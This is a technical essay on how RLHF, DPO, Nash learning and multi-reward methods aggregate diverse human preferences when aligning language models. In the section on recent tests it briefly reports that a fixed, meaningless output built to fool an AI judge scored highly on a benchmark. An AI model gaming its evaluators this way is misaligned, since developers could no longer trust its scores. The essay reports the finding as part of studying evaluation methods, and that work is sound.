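An example with $\eta = 10$ shows why some loss is unavoidable. Suppose one of many responses is special. About 4.8% of people value it at 1 and all the others at 0, while the remaining 95.2% value it at 0 and each of the others at 0.01. Every comparison then splits 50 to 50, because the few who love the special response almost always choose it, while the rest choose the other response only 52.5% of the time. The special response gives five times as much average reward as any other, but a method that sees one comparison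 per person can find it only by luck.

The drift penalty can make RLHF's worst case much worse, with distortion growing exponentially in $\eta$. In Gölz and colleagues' example, most comparisons involve a response that the starting policy almost never writes. The penalty stops the trained policy from writing that response much more often, so it has to choose between two others, whose scores depend mainly on how they did against the rare one. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues) shows that the exponential growth is caused by this mismatch between the responses being compared and those the starting policy usually writes. If the compared responses come from the starting policy, a version of RLHF that limits extreme rewards has a distortion within a constant factor of the minimum. Developers therefore have a good reason to collect comparisons of the starting policy's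 own outputs.

All these bounds are for the worst possible population, so we can't use them to estimate how much benefit RLHF loses with ordinary users. That loss depends on how often a few people care far more than everyone else.

### A qualified defence of one reward

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) argues that a single reward can be the right target when one policy has to serve people who want different things, provided it is the average of the different user types' rewards. A developer may need a single policy because the system can't tell which type a user belongs to, or because a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste.

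Shirali and colleagues argue for averaging people's rewards. Their argument starts from the fact that choices reveal only the differences between a person's rewards. Suppose type 1 users give replies Y and Z rewards of 1 and 3, and type 2 users give them 5 and 2. A developer who wants to help the worse-off type picks Z, because its lowest reward is 2 and Y's is 1. Now add 5 to both of type 1's rewards. Nobody's choices change, but Y's lowest reward is now 5 and Z's is still 2, so the developer picks Y. Y has the higher average in both cases. They prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of the types' rewards avoids this kind of reversal, and they recommend weighting people equally because unequal weights would need a strong justification.

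This shows which targets comparisons can identify, but it doesn't show that the average is fair. In another of their examples, a third of users value long summaries at 4, medium ones at 1 and short ones at 0. Another third swap the values for long and short, and the last third value medium summaries at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries both average 1.33 and medium ones average only 1, but medium summaries win 50.3% of comparisons against either alternative, so RLHF and DPO rank them first. Shirali and colleagues call this promoting mediocrity. But a long summary is worth nothing to two-thirds of users, and many people would prefer the compromise.

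The average does have an advantage over a Borda ranking, because it doesn't depend on which responses happen to be compared. Shirali and colleagues tested how much this matters by estimating different groups' rewards from answers to 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions. Changing how often each option appeared in comparisons could change the Borda ranking for 306 questions (20%) and the winner for 136 (9%). These figures are only a rough guide to RLHF, because the options were survey answers rather than AI responses and the rewards came from a model of how people choose.

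Estimating the average requires some information about the evaluators. The least demanding option is to record which pairs of comparisons came from the same person. The developer can then estimate how much the chance of choosing a response varies between people, which is also what a retest measures, and use this to correct the DPO loss. The correction is only approximate. In the weight-loss example, it would raise Y's estimated advantage from 0.16 to about 0.19, further from the true value of −0.095, because the variance doesn't show that the strongest feelings are all on one side.

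The most demanding option is to have every type of user judge every pair. Shirali and colleagues show that direct training, as in DPO, can then be consistent, meaning it finds the best policy given enough data. But it must discard every pair on which the types disagree. If each panel has nine people who mildly prefer Y and one who strongly prefers Z, as in the weight-loss example, panels unanimously choose Z about 2.6 times as often as they unanimously choose Y. The logarithm of the odds for Y among unanimous panels is −0.95, which is the sum of the ten members' reward differences, so dividing by ten gives the correct average difference. However, only about one panel in 2,800 is unanimous.

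Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, no consistent loss of this kind can use the other panels. Developers must therefore give up consistency, waste most of their data or abandon direct training. If they abandon direct training, they learn a separate reward for each type, average those rewards and use the result to relabel the comparisons.

Another test of the unanimous-label method used Llama-3-8B and three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. The method raised the reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9%, and the DPO policy's from 67.4% to 71.7%. But the simulation kept redrawing the three users' answers to each pair until they agreed. Real evaluators would have to answer the same question repeatedly, and these figures don't account for that extra work.

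### What richer questions reveal

Other researchers have looked for small additions to the usual comparison that would reveal more about the population.

| What evaluators provide | Added cost | Evidence from real people |
|---|---|---|
| Two comparisons linked to the same person | A second comparison, or only an anonymous identifier if people already make several | None, theory only |
| Whether a preference is strong | One more click | None, theory only |
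| The best of three responses | A third response to read | Ratings of sushi, jokes and films |
| The time taken to choose | Almost none | Choices between payments at different dates |

*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) represents each response as a list of features and each person as a list of weights on those features. It proves that two comparisons per person, from enough people, reveal how the weights are distributed across the population. A developer could then penalise unequal benefits as well as raise the average benefit. One comparison per person isn't enough for this, because a population split into two strongly opposed halves can give the same 50-50 result as one in which nobody cares.

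Ge and colleagues also prove that one comparison per person is enough to find the response with the highest average reward. This doesn't contradict Shirali and colleagues, because Ge and colleagues make the stronger assumption that everyone's weights have the same overall length. People can then differ in what they care about but not in how much they care in total. In the weight-loss example, the 10% could care more about calorie targets only by caring less about something else. Their method also requires the developer to produce pairs of responses that differ in any chosen combination of features, which would be difficult with real text.

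In the same setting, one answer per person is enough to recover the whole distribution if people also say whether their preference is strong. But everyone must mean the same thing by "strong", and even three psychiatrists who had trained together could not agree on what a good disclaimer was. The developer must also control how much the two responses differ. Still, many datasets already include strength ratings, so trying this would take little effort.

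**Best-of-three choices.** *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) studies whether people who like one item also tend to like another. Suppose people split 50-50 on every pair in a set of three responses. If their rewards for the three are unrelated, each response is the favourite of a third of people. If two of the responses are near-copies, about half of people like the remaining one best. Pairwise comparisons can't distinguish these cases, but best-of-three choices can.

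The proof assumes that rewards are normally distributed across the population. Because a normal distribution is symmetric, the response most people prefer in a pair always has the higher average reward. The weight-loss example, where a small minority has very strong feelings, doesn't fit this assumption. Three-way choices are therefore more useful for learning which preferences go together than for protecting such a minority. The number of choices needed grows with the square of the number of responses, and the guarantee becomes very weak if some orderings of three responses are rare.

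Cherapanamjeri and colleagues tested the new model by using a person's ranking of four items to predict that person's choice between two others. On real data, accuracy was between 57% and 68%, at most about two points better than the standard model and often no better. The new model was more useful for choosing a set of items. For a two-item sushi menu, the standard model picked fatty tuna and tuna, which appeal to similar people. The new model picked tuna and sea urchin, which divides opinion, and more people found their favourite on the menu.

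*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses a model from psychology in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold for one of two options. A larger difference in reward makes the evidence build up faster, so the person decides sooner. If we ignore the response times, the choices in this model follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly.

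Response times still indicate how strongly people care when their choices are almost certain. Under this model, the 90% in the weight-loss example take, on average, 99% as long as someone with no preference, and the 10% take 43% as long. If the minority's difference were −10, they would take 20% as long, although their choices would hardly change. Echenique and colleagues prove that weighting choices suitably by response time recovers the population's average difference, even if each person is anonymous and answers only once.

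Their method assumes everyone has the same threshold, so a cautious person who takes longer over every decision would look like someone with weak preferences. They tested it on data from people choosing between smaller payments soon and larger payments later. It did as well as a version that knew the threshold in advance. A method that used choices alone kept a bias that more data didn't remove. But choosing between payments takes little reading. When an expert spends an hour comparing two legal memos, most of that time goes on reading and checking, and the effect of preference strength on the total may be too faint to use. The researchers discuss how to allow for the time people need to take in the options, but the experiment doesn't show this would work for long documents.

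### Comparing strength between people

All these methods need a common scale for different people's preferences, and each assumes one. Gölz and colleagues limit everyone's rewards to between 0 and 1, Ge and colleagues give everyone the same total strength, and Echenique and colleagues give everyone the same threshold.

The choice of scale can decide the result. In the weight-loss example, the 10% choose Z 99% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this implies a very large benefit, but they may just be more decisive than other people. If the same benefit produced a reward difference 1.3 times as large for them as for everyone else, correcting for this would make the average slightly favour Y. Choices alone can't show whether this is so. Response times may not settle it either, because a decisive person might answer quickly even with little at stake.

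Voting theory explains why people are still tempted to compare benefits between individuals. Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining people's rankings can satisfy a short list of basic fairness and efficiency conditions. Echenique and colleagues point to a 1977 result by Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers, which shows that a rule such as maximising the average benefit becomes possible once we can compare benefits between people. Researchers disagree about whether such comparisons are meaningful, and measuring response times more precisely won't settle the question.

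Even with a reliable scale, people could disagree about whether strength of feeling should count. One person may feel strongly about a reply because it could make them ill, and another because it speaks kindly of a group they despise. Shirali and colleagues say that how to combine rewards is a social and policy question, and that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

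## Training on comparisons without a reward score

RLHF fits a score to people's comparisons, and DPO does the same implicitly. Other methods fit no score and instead train the policy to win as many comparisons as possible against any rival policy. The main argument for them is that majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which no set of scores can represent.

### How consistent people produce a circular majority

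Suppose a user has found out that a friend's partner is cheating, and asks what to do. Reply A advises telling the friend now. Reply B advises confronting the partner first. Reply C sets out the considerations and recommends nothing. Every evaluator has a consistent ranking:

| Ranking, best to worst | Share of evaluators |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 35% |
| B, C, A | 25% |
| C, A, B | 20% |
| C, B, A | 20% |

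Reply A beats reply B with 55% of the vote, B beats C with 60%, and C beats A with 65%. Whichever reply the developer picks, a majority would prefer another, so there is no Condorcet winner.

A reward model cannot match every majority preference in the circle. If evaluators see all pairs equally often, B and C tie for the highest Borda score and get the same reward, although 60% of people prefer B to C. A policy trained hard on the reward would almost always write B if that share rose to 61%, and C if it fell to 59%.

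### A mixture that nothing beats

A developer can avoid choosing by letting the policy draw lots. A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over responses that no other distribution beats in expected majority margin. According to Halpern and colleagues, Germain Kreweras introduced the idea in 1965 and Peter Fishburn developed it in the 1980s. If $p(y,z)$ is the share of evaluators who prefer $y$ to $z$, the margin is $M(y,z) = p(y,z) - p(z,y)$, and the lottery $\pi^*$ has to satisfy

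$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*,\; z\sim q}\big[\,M(y,z)\,\big] \ge 0 \quad \text{for every distribution } q$$

With three responses in a circle, each one's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. The margins are 20 points between B and C, 30 between C and A, and 10 between A and B, so the lottery plays A, B and C with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6. To check it, take each reply in turn as a challenger:

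| Challenger | Against A (1/3) | Against B (1/2) | Against C (1/6) | Against the lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 55% | 35% | 50% |
| B | 45% | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| C | 65% | 40% | 50% | 50% |

No reply wins more than half the time, so no mixture of replies can either.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proposes this rule for language models. It points out that the lottery gives a Condorcet winner probability one whenever there is one, and that linear programming can find the lottery quickly. The lottery also changes less abruptly than the reward in this example. With 61% for B over C instead of 60%, it would choose A, B and C about 35%, 48% and 16% of the time. But it does jump when a majority in the circle reverses. If A's majority over B shrank to almost nothing, the lottery would still choose A about 40% of the time. If B then edged ahead, B would beat both rivals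 and A's probability would drop to zero.

### Nash learning, step by step

A language model can write too many different responses for anyone to tabulate the margins between every pair. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) proposed approximating the lottery by training the model.

1. **Fit a preference model.** It reads a prompt and two responses together and outputs $p(y,y')$, the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. Training is ordinary supervised learning on human comparisons. Because the model never has to place a response on a common scale, it can represent a circle. With unlimited data its answers also wouldn't depend on which other responses were in the dataset, unlike Borda scores.

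2. **Set up a game.** Two players each choose a policy, and each player's payoff is the chance that their policy's response is preferred:

$$P(\pi \succ \pi') = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x),\; y'\sim\pi'(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,p(y,y')\,\big]$$

Training aims to find the policy with the best worst-case result against any opposing policy. When both players use this policy, they are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither can do better by changing strategy alone. For a single prompt and a fixed list of responses, this policy is the maximal lottery.

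3. **Penalise drift.** As in RLHF, each player pays for moving away from the starting model:

$$P_\beta(\pi \succ \pi') = P(\pi \succ \pi') - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Munos and colleagues prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium. In the example, if the starting model writes the three replies equally often and $\beta = 0.05$, the model at equilibrium writes A, B and C about 24%, 48% and 28% of the time. These frequencies are partway between those of the starting model and those of the lottery.

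4. **Update against a moving opponent.** If the policy only plays against itself, it can chase its own tail. From equal shares, B and C both beat the average opponent, so they become more common. B then gains on C, A gains on B, C gains on A, and the policy may circle the equilibrium without reaching it. The proposed algorithm, Nash-MD, instead uses an opponent $\bar\pi_t$ that lies between the current policy and the starting model. With step size $\alpha$,

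$$\bar\pi_t(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1-\alpha\beta}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\alpha\beta}, \qquad \pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \bar\pi_t(y)\,e^{\,\alpha P(y \succ \bar\pi_t)}$$

The more often a response beats this opponent, the more its probability grows.

5. **Stop near the equilibrium.** With suitably shrinking steps, the policy's KL distance from the equilibrium after $T$ updates is at most $8/(\beta^2(T+1))$. The latest policy itself converges. Many standard methods for solving such games guarantee this only for the average of all past policies, and storing dozens of copies of a large language model is impractical.

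The proof covers a policy stored as a table of probabilities. For a real language model, Munos and colleagues sample one response from the policy and one from the opponent, then use $p(y,y') - \tfrac12$, minus the drift penalty, as the reward in ordinary reinforcement learning. Training still maximises a number, but that number depends on both responses and changes as the opponent changes.

### The summarisation test

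Munos and colleagues tried the method on the Reddit summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' project. They trained a preference model and a reward model, each with 3 billion parameters, on 92,820 comparisons. The preference model predicted human choices slightly better, with a peak accuracy of about 78% against 76%. They then trained a smaller summarising model for 10,000 steps with each of several methods. PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model, judged which summaries were better, with no human evaluators.

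| Opponent during training | Wins against the RLHF model | Wins against the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| The current policy (self-play) | 48.9% | 98.3% |
| Mixture, 12.5% weight on the starting model | 59.8% | 98.2% |
| Mixture, 75% weight on the starting model | 28.4% | 96.5% |
| The starting model alone | 14.8% | 94.3% |

Each figure is uncertain by up to 2.3 points. The RLHF model beat the starting model 99.0% of the time, so it was a strong baseline.

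The 59.8% is the best result from six mixtures, the lowest of which scored 28.4%, so some of the lead may come from picking the winner afterwards. The methods also used different learned models and different drift penalties. Munos and colleagues say they meant to show that the method works in practice, not that it is superior. The test also doesn't show that circular preferences matter, because the best mixture beat all 13 other models with PaLM 2 as the judge, and a plain ranking would have put it first too.

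### Cheaper versions

Reinforcement learning against a moving opponent is expensive, and later methods simplify it. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024), or SPPO, works in rounds. The current policy writes several responses to each prompt, and a preference model compares them to estimate each one's win rate $w$ against that policy. The next policy then learns to satisfy

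$$\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)} \approx \alpha\big(w(y) - \tfrac12\big)$$

A response that wins 70% of the time becomes more likely, and one that wins 30% becomes less likely by the same factor. The update is a regression on stored responses, so it needs no reinforcement learning, but the guarantee again covers only the average of the policies. *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) also works in rounds and trains on judged pairs of responses with a loss much like DPO's.

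Training on comparisons also takes more computation, since comparing 64 responses with one another requires 2,016 calls to a preference model, whereas scoring them requires only 64 calls to a reward model. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) reduces this computation by giving each response a short list of numbers instead of a single score. A formula then computes the preference between any two responses from their lists, and it can represent circular preferences, in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

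Another approach leaves the model's weights unchanged. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) samples up to 64 responses from an 8-billion-parameter model, solves the game among them and uses the result to choose its answer. This moves the extra computation from training to each request.

In practice, methods that make these savings tend to use AI models instead of people to compare responses. *S-SPPO* (2026), which refines SPPO, says labels usually come from an off-the-shelf model such as PairRM. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* also used an AI judge to decide wins on its three datasets.

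The most recent test has the same limitation. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (November 2026), a study of direct Nash optimisation, reports that its model won 70.18% of comparisons with GPT-4-0613, a 2023 model, after a correction for length. AI judges supplied the training labels and decided the comparisons. In the main runs, the same model judged the results and generated the training data, which is known to favour the trained model. The study also notes that one fixed, meaningless output designed to fool the judge scored 86.5% on a similar public benchmark. Its runs of SPPO and of DPO on fresh samples ended below the model they started from, but they had little tuning, so they don't settle which method is best. The study did not test direct Nash optimisation on circular preferences, although handling them is the reason for using it.

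### How often real preferences are circular

There is less reason to use a maximal lottery if circles are rare, because it will nearly always pick a single winner. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that when people rank responses at random, the chance of a circle approaches 100% as the number of responses grows. With three people and three responses, the chance is only 1 in 18. Circles are less likely when real people do the ranking, since they mostly agree that a rude or useless response is worse than a good one. A circle among mediocre responses does no harm if some other response beats them all.

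The empirical evidence is mostly about something else:

- *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* tested its method on sets of 216 to 363 circular examples, but its researchers built them by switching criteria between comparisons, for instance from honesty to helpfulness. They show that a model can learn a circle, and say nothing about how often people produce one.
- *Beyond Arrow* (2026) found circles in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The "voters" were measures such as accuracy, running time and output length, and one circle among any three AI models was enough for a subject to count.
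- *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports that a language model's own repeated comparisons can form circles, which may be several consistent orderings mixed together. When an AI judge supplies the labels, a circle may therefore reflect the judge's shifting standards and not a disagreement among people.

None of this work measures how often human majorities over chatbot replies are circular. The Habermas Machine's elections contain full rankings, so counting the circular majorities in them would give a first estimate, at least for political statements.

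### The distortion guarantee

The best theoretical argument for Nash learning doesn't depend on circles. Gölz and colleagues prove that it keeps distortion, the worst-case shortfall in average reward, at or below $K(\eta)$, the lowest level that any method can guarantee from one anonymous comparison per person. The proof is short:

1. The equilibrium policy wins at least half its comparisons against every permitted rival. That includes the policy $\pi_{\text{best}}$ with the highest average reward, even though nobody knows which one it is.
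2. For rewards $u$ and $v$ between 0 and 1, a straight line limits how far the logistic curve can rise:

$$\sigma\big(\eta(u-v)\big) - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \eta\big(\tfrac14 u - \ell v\big), \qquad \ell = \frac{\sigma(\eta)-\tfrac12}{\eta}$$

3. Let $u$ be a person's reward from the equilibrium policy and $v$ their reward from $\pi_{\text{best}}$. By step 1, the left side averages at least zero over people and responses. The right side must too, so the best average reward is at most $1/(4\ell) = K(\eta)$ times the equilibrium's.

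The same argument for RLHF needs the straight-line bound twice, because Borda compares responses only by how each does against other responses. This gives the weaker limit $K(\eta)^2$. Unlike the RLHF guarantee, the one for Nash learning also holds under any drift penalty and for any mix of compared pairs, provided every pair has some chance of appearing.

Even the smallest worst-case distortion can be large. The method guarantees only about 40% of the best possible average reward at $\eta = 5$, and 20% at $\eta = 10$. It also doesn't account for how strongly people feel. With only two replies, a maximal lottery is a majority vote, so for the user who wanted help losing weight it would always give the calorie target that harms a minority.

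### What the method doesn't repair

**Training without a reward score needs many comparisons.** A table of preferences among 100 responses has 4,950 entries, whereas a reward model gives them 100 scores. The error terms in Gölz and colleagues' proof grow quickly when some responses rarely appear in the data. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) shows that its algorithm needs fewer comparisons if one response in each pair comes from the current policy. The number needed then grows with the number of responses, rather than with the number of pairs, as it does when all pairs are equally likely. But evaluators must then compare responses while training runs, which would be slow with experts who need an hour per comparison.

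Exact copies of a reply are harmless because they just share the original's probability, but Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can affect the lottery however close they are. Suppose the developer adds a rewording of reply A that does as well as A against B and C, and 51% of people prefer the rewording to A. A's probability falls from a third to zero, and the rewording gets that third. This hardly matters if the two give the same advice, because their combined probability is still a third. Copies distort Borda more seriously because they can change which answer wins.

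**Nash learning still pools everyone into one population.** The lottery would always give the bereaved user the religious reply, which 60% of evaluators ranked first and 40% ranked last. The distortion guarantee covers the population's average, not any group within it. Brodkey and colleagues measured the difference by simulating one comparison per person from 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. For the worst-served of six overlapping groups, such as people of a certain age or coffee experts, Nash learning had a distortion of 1.28. Serving the four coffees at random gave 1.12, and a policy that could take group membership into account reached 1.08. Nash learning raised the average across everybody but left several groups worse off.

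The coffee test was easy because none of the options was bad. In a second study, Claude Haiku 4.5 played 16 invented personas and rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?", two of which were wrong. Random choice was worse for the worst-served group than Nash learning (1.74 against 1.36, where lower is better), because it still sometimes gave the wrong answers.

**The method inherits evaluators' errors.** If most hurried evaluators prefer a convincing mistake to the correct answer, the preference model learns this, and the equilibrium policy will favour the mistake. Evaluator error can also create circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, when evaluators check one pair for accuracy and judge the next by its tone.

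### Should a model draw lots between contested answers?

Language models already generate text partly at random, so a lottery is less strange here than it would be in a court. Any fixed choice among A, B and C overrules a majority, and using a lottery at least doesn't hide this. Munos and colleagues argue that when groups of similar size want different things, a mixture of answers fits their diversity better than giving everyone the same answer.

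But the lottery doesn't choose replies in proportion to how many evaluators rank them first. In the cheating example, C is the first choice of 40% of evaluators but appears one time in six, while B is the first choice of 25% and appears half the time. The probabilities depend on the margins between pairs of replies, so if one reply beats each of the others with 51%, it is always chosen, and the replies preferred by the other 49% never appear. Someone who wants the replies users see to reflect the split in opinion would need a different rule.

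Choosing answers at random also means that two people with the same dilemma could get opposite advice, and that one person could ask again until the model gives the answer they hoped for. A developer could prevent the repeated asking by making the random choice only once for each user, but different users could still get opposite advice. These problems don't matter much for the opening line of a story. But when a question has one correct answer, such as a question about a drug dose, a circular vote means that the evaluators could not tell which answer was correct, and the developer should find out before training on the vote.

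For many contested questions, the list may be missing a better reply. Suppose we add a reply D that recommends telling the friend, explains why some people would go to the partner first, and describes what might change the advice. If majorities prefer D to each of A, B and C, the lottery will always select D.

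## Learning several rewards in place of one

A reward model and a maximal lottery both pool everyone's comparisons to determine what the policy should write. Developers can keep more of the disagreement by learning a range of scores for each response, a reward for each group of evaluators, or a reward for each person. Finer divisions can describe people more accurately, but they leave fewer comparisons for learning each reward. Someone also has to decide which reward to use for a given answer.

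### A range of scores for each response

The smallest change keeps one model for everybody but has it predict a spread of scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this distributional preference learning. In one version, the model gives each response $y$ a mean score $\mu(y)$ and a standard deviation $s(y)$, and predicts choices with

$$P(y \succ z) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(y)-\mu(z)}{\sqrt{s(y)^2+s(z)^2}}\right)$$

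where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic one. A second version divides the scale into evenly spaced scores and gives each response a probability of having each one.

Comparing a response with several others can show whether it is mediocre or divisive, which a single comparison can't. Suppose a weak response has a mean reward of −1 and a strong one a mean of 1, both with a standard deviation of 0.5. A mediocre response with a mean of 0 and the same standard deviation beats the weak one 92% of the time and the strong one 8% of the time. A divisive response with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3 beats them 63% and 37% of the time. An ordinary reward model would give the mediocre and divisive responses the same score.

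Siththaranjan and colleagues tested whether the method could detect a known conflict, using the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons from Anthropic's project. They calculated the share of variation in scores that came from differences between responses rather than from the spread of scores for each response. With the first version, this share was 89% for helpfulness labels alone, 77% for harmlessness labels alone and 53% for both together. The models had no information about which standard an evaluator had applied, so the drop is a useful warning sign. The second version showed the same pattern at lower levels (63%, 53% and 41%), so the share can be used to compare datasets but doesn't measure disagreement on an absolute scale.

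A cautious developer can also rank responses by a low point in their range, such as the 1st percentile. For the second version, trained on both kinds of label, this reduced how often the model preferred a jailbroken response to a safe one:

| Ranking method | Jailbroken response ranks higher | Accuracy on helpfulness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, ranked by average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
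| Range of scores, ranked by 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The gain comes entirely from ranking cautiously, since ranking by the average did worse than the ordinary reward model. But the cautious ranking still preferred jailbroken responses far more often than a model trained on harmlessness alone, which preferred them 3.7% of the time.

Ranking responses cautiously, by their 1st-percentile reward, can also be a mistake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant for college applicants, most of whom are well-off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, US government aid for low-income students. The information matters enormously to a minority, but the ranking could penalise it for mildly annoying the majority and ignore what the minority gains.

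The method cannot offer the two groups different replies. It draws the two responses' scores independently, although the same person judges both, so the model learns where people disagree but not which people tend to agree with each other.

### A reward for each group

One reason to learn separate rewards is that pooled feedback can represent a minority's preferences much less accurately than the majority's. Suppose a minority makes up 20% of evaluators and chooses reply Y over reply Z 90% of the time, while the majority chooses Y 20% of the time. In the pooled data, Y wins 34% of comparisons, which is 14 percentage points above the majority's rate and 56 below the minority's.

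Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, extend this to rewards that are weighted sums of features. If $\theta$ is the list of weights fitted to everyone and $\theta_u$ the list that fits group $u$, they prove that

$$\|\theta-\theta_u\| \;\ge\; \frac{\varepsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{4D}$$

Here $\eta_u$ is the group's share of evaluators and $D$ limits the size of the features. If groups are ranked by how far their choices differ from those of some reference group, $\varepsilon$ is the gap between group $u$ and the next most distant group. The mismatch is therefore worst for groups that are both small and unusual. Chakraborty and colleagues also show that a policy trained on the pooled reward must fall short of the best policy for such a group, which they call an impossibility result.

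Their remedy has two parts. The first sorts evaluators into groups with a method called expectation-maximisation:

1. Choose the number of groups and start with a reward model for each.
2. Assign each evaluator to the group whose reward model makes their past choices most likely.
3. Refit each group's reward model to the comparisons made by its members.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the assignments settle.

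Learning a separate reward for each group of people with similar preferences requires a record of which comparisons came from the same person, but no information about age, religion or politics. The number of groups is a judgement call. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that adding groups reduces the mismatch between members and their group's reward, but increases the error from having less data for each group.

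The second part trains a single policy for the group it serves worst:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{u}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,r_u(x,y)\,\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Each round of training finds the group with the lowest average reward under the current policy and updates the policy to raise that group's reward. In theory, the resulting policy is also the best one for a particular weighted average of the group rewards. So a single reward could still serve several groups, but the impossibility result shows that fitting a reward to pooled comparisons won't find the right one.

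Comparisons don't show who is worst off, so the rule has the same problem that led Shirali and colleagues to prefer averages. A developer has to set each group's zero point by convention, and that choice may determine whom the policy serves.

Chakraborty and colleagues tested both parts with GPT-4 playing the evaluators. They first varied the balance between two groups with conflicting tastes and measured how well one shared reward model predicted each group's choices:

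| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

When the majority outnumbered the minority 2 to 1, the shared model already did no better than chance for the minority. In a test with 60 simulated users from two equal groups, the sorting method placed every user in the correct group by the fourth round. Real evaluators are unlikely to separate as cleanly, because each simulated user was instructed to hold one of two preferences.

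The gains for the trained policy are less certain. GPT-4 compared each policy's answers to 50 prompts with those of the starting model, Tulu2-7B. The max-min policy won 57.5% of comparisons by the first group's standard and 60.0% by the second's. A policy trained on one reward with a 10-to-1 majority won 55.1% and 45.1%. But the max-min policy's reward models appear to have learned from groups of equal size. A policy trained on one reward learned from equal groups won 56.0% and 52.0%, so the max-min policy led it by only 1.5 and 8 points. For the two other pairs of groups tested, the lead over that baseline was between 0.8 and 2.9 points, which could easily be chance with 50 prompts.

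### When the minority is very small

A reward model trained only on one group's comparisons has little data if the group is small. If a minority supplied 1% of a dataset's 10,000 comparisons, its reward model has only 100 to learn from, and its typical error is about ten times that of a model trained on all 10,000. Max-min training then optimises heavily for an inaccurate estimate of what that group wants.

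*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated a small experiment from the max-min study with minorities of different sizes and found this effect. The minority needed to supply about 20% of the data before it did roughly as well as the majority. The paper's remedy splits each group's reward into a shared part and a group-specific part, $\theta_u = B\,w_u$. The matrix $B$ describes a few traits that anyone might care about, such as brevity, and the model learns it from everybody's comparisons. The short list $w_u$ sets how much group $u$ cares about each trait.

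They compared the two approaches in two tasks, with formulas standing in for people. In the film-review task, the majority wanted short text and the minority wanted text that was positive and, to a lesser degree, short. In the maths task, both groups gave correct answers a weight of 20%, but the majority otherwise wanted brevity and the minority wanted elaborate step-by-step reasoning. The table shows the minority's average score for the trained policy's responses:

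| Minority share | Reviews, separate rewards | Reviews, shared traits | Maths, separate rewards | Maths, shared traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

For comparison, max-min policies trained on the true formulas scored 0.808 and 0.415. Sharing traits helped small minorities in both tasks, but in maths separate rewards did better once the minority supplied 15% of the data. This makes sense because using the majority's data helps most when a group has little of its own, and the two maths groups wanted nearly opposite things. The maths scores for separate rewards also fall and then rise as the minority grows, so some of these differences are probably due to chance in training.

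### Several rewards that reproduce the vote

Sorting people into groups assumes that each person belongs to the same group on every question. But someone may agree with religious evaluators about grief and with secular ones about schools. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) drops the groups and requires only that a set of weighted rewards reproduce the split in votes on each pair of responses. If 60% of evaluators prefer one response to another, rewards with 60% of the total weight should rank the preferred response higher.

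In the bereavement example, two rewards are enough to reproduce all three votes exactly, one for the 60% who rank religious comfort first and one for the 40% who rank it last. The single Bradley-Terry reward missed each vote by 18 points.

A large population doesn't need many more rewards than a small one. If we draw $k$ evaluators at random and give each one's reward equal weight, the average squared error in the vote share $p$ is $p(1-p)/k$, which is at most $1/(4k)$. With 25 rewards, the typical error is therefore at most 10 percentage points, whether the population is a thousand or a billion. In practice, nobody observes the evaluators' full rewards. Halpern and colleagues also prove that finding a perfect set of rewards is computationally intractable in general, even for one prompt with known vote shares.

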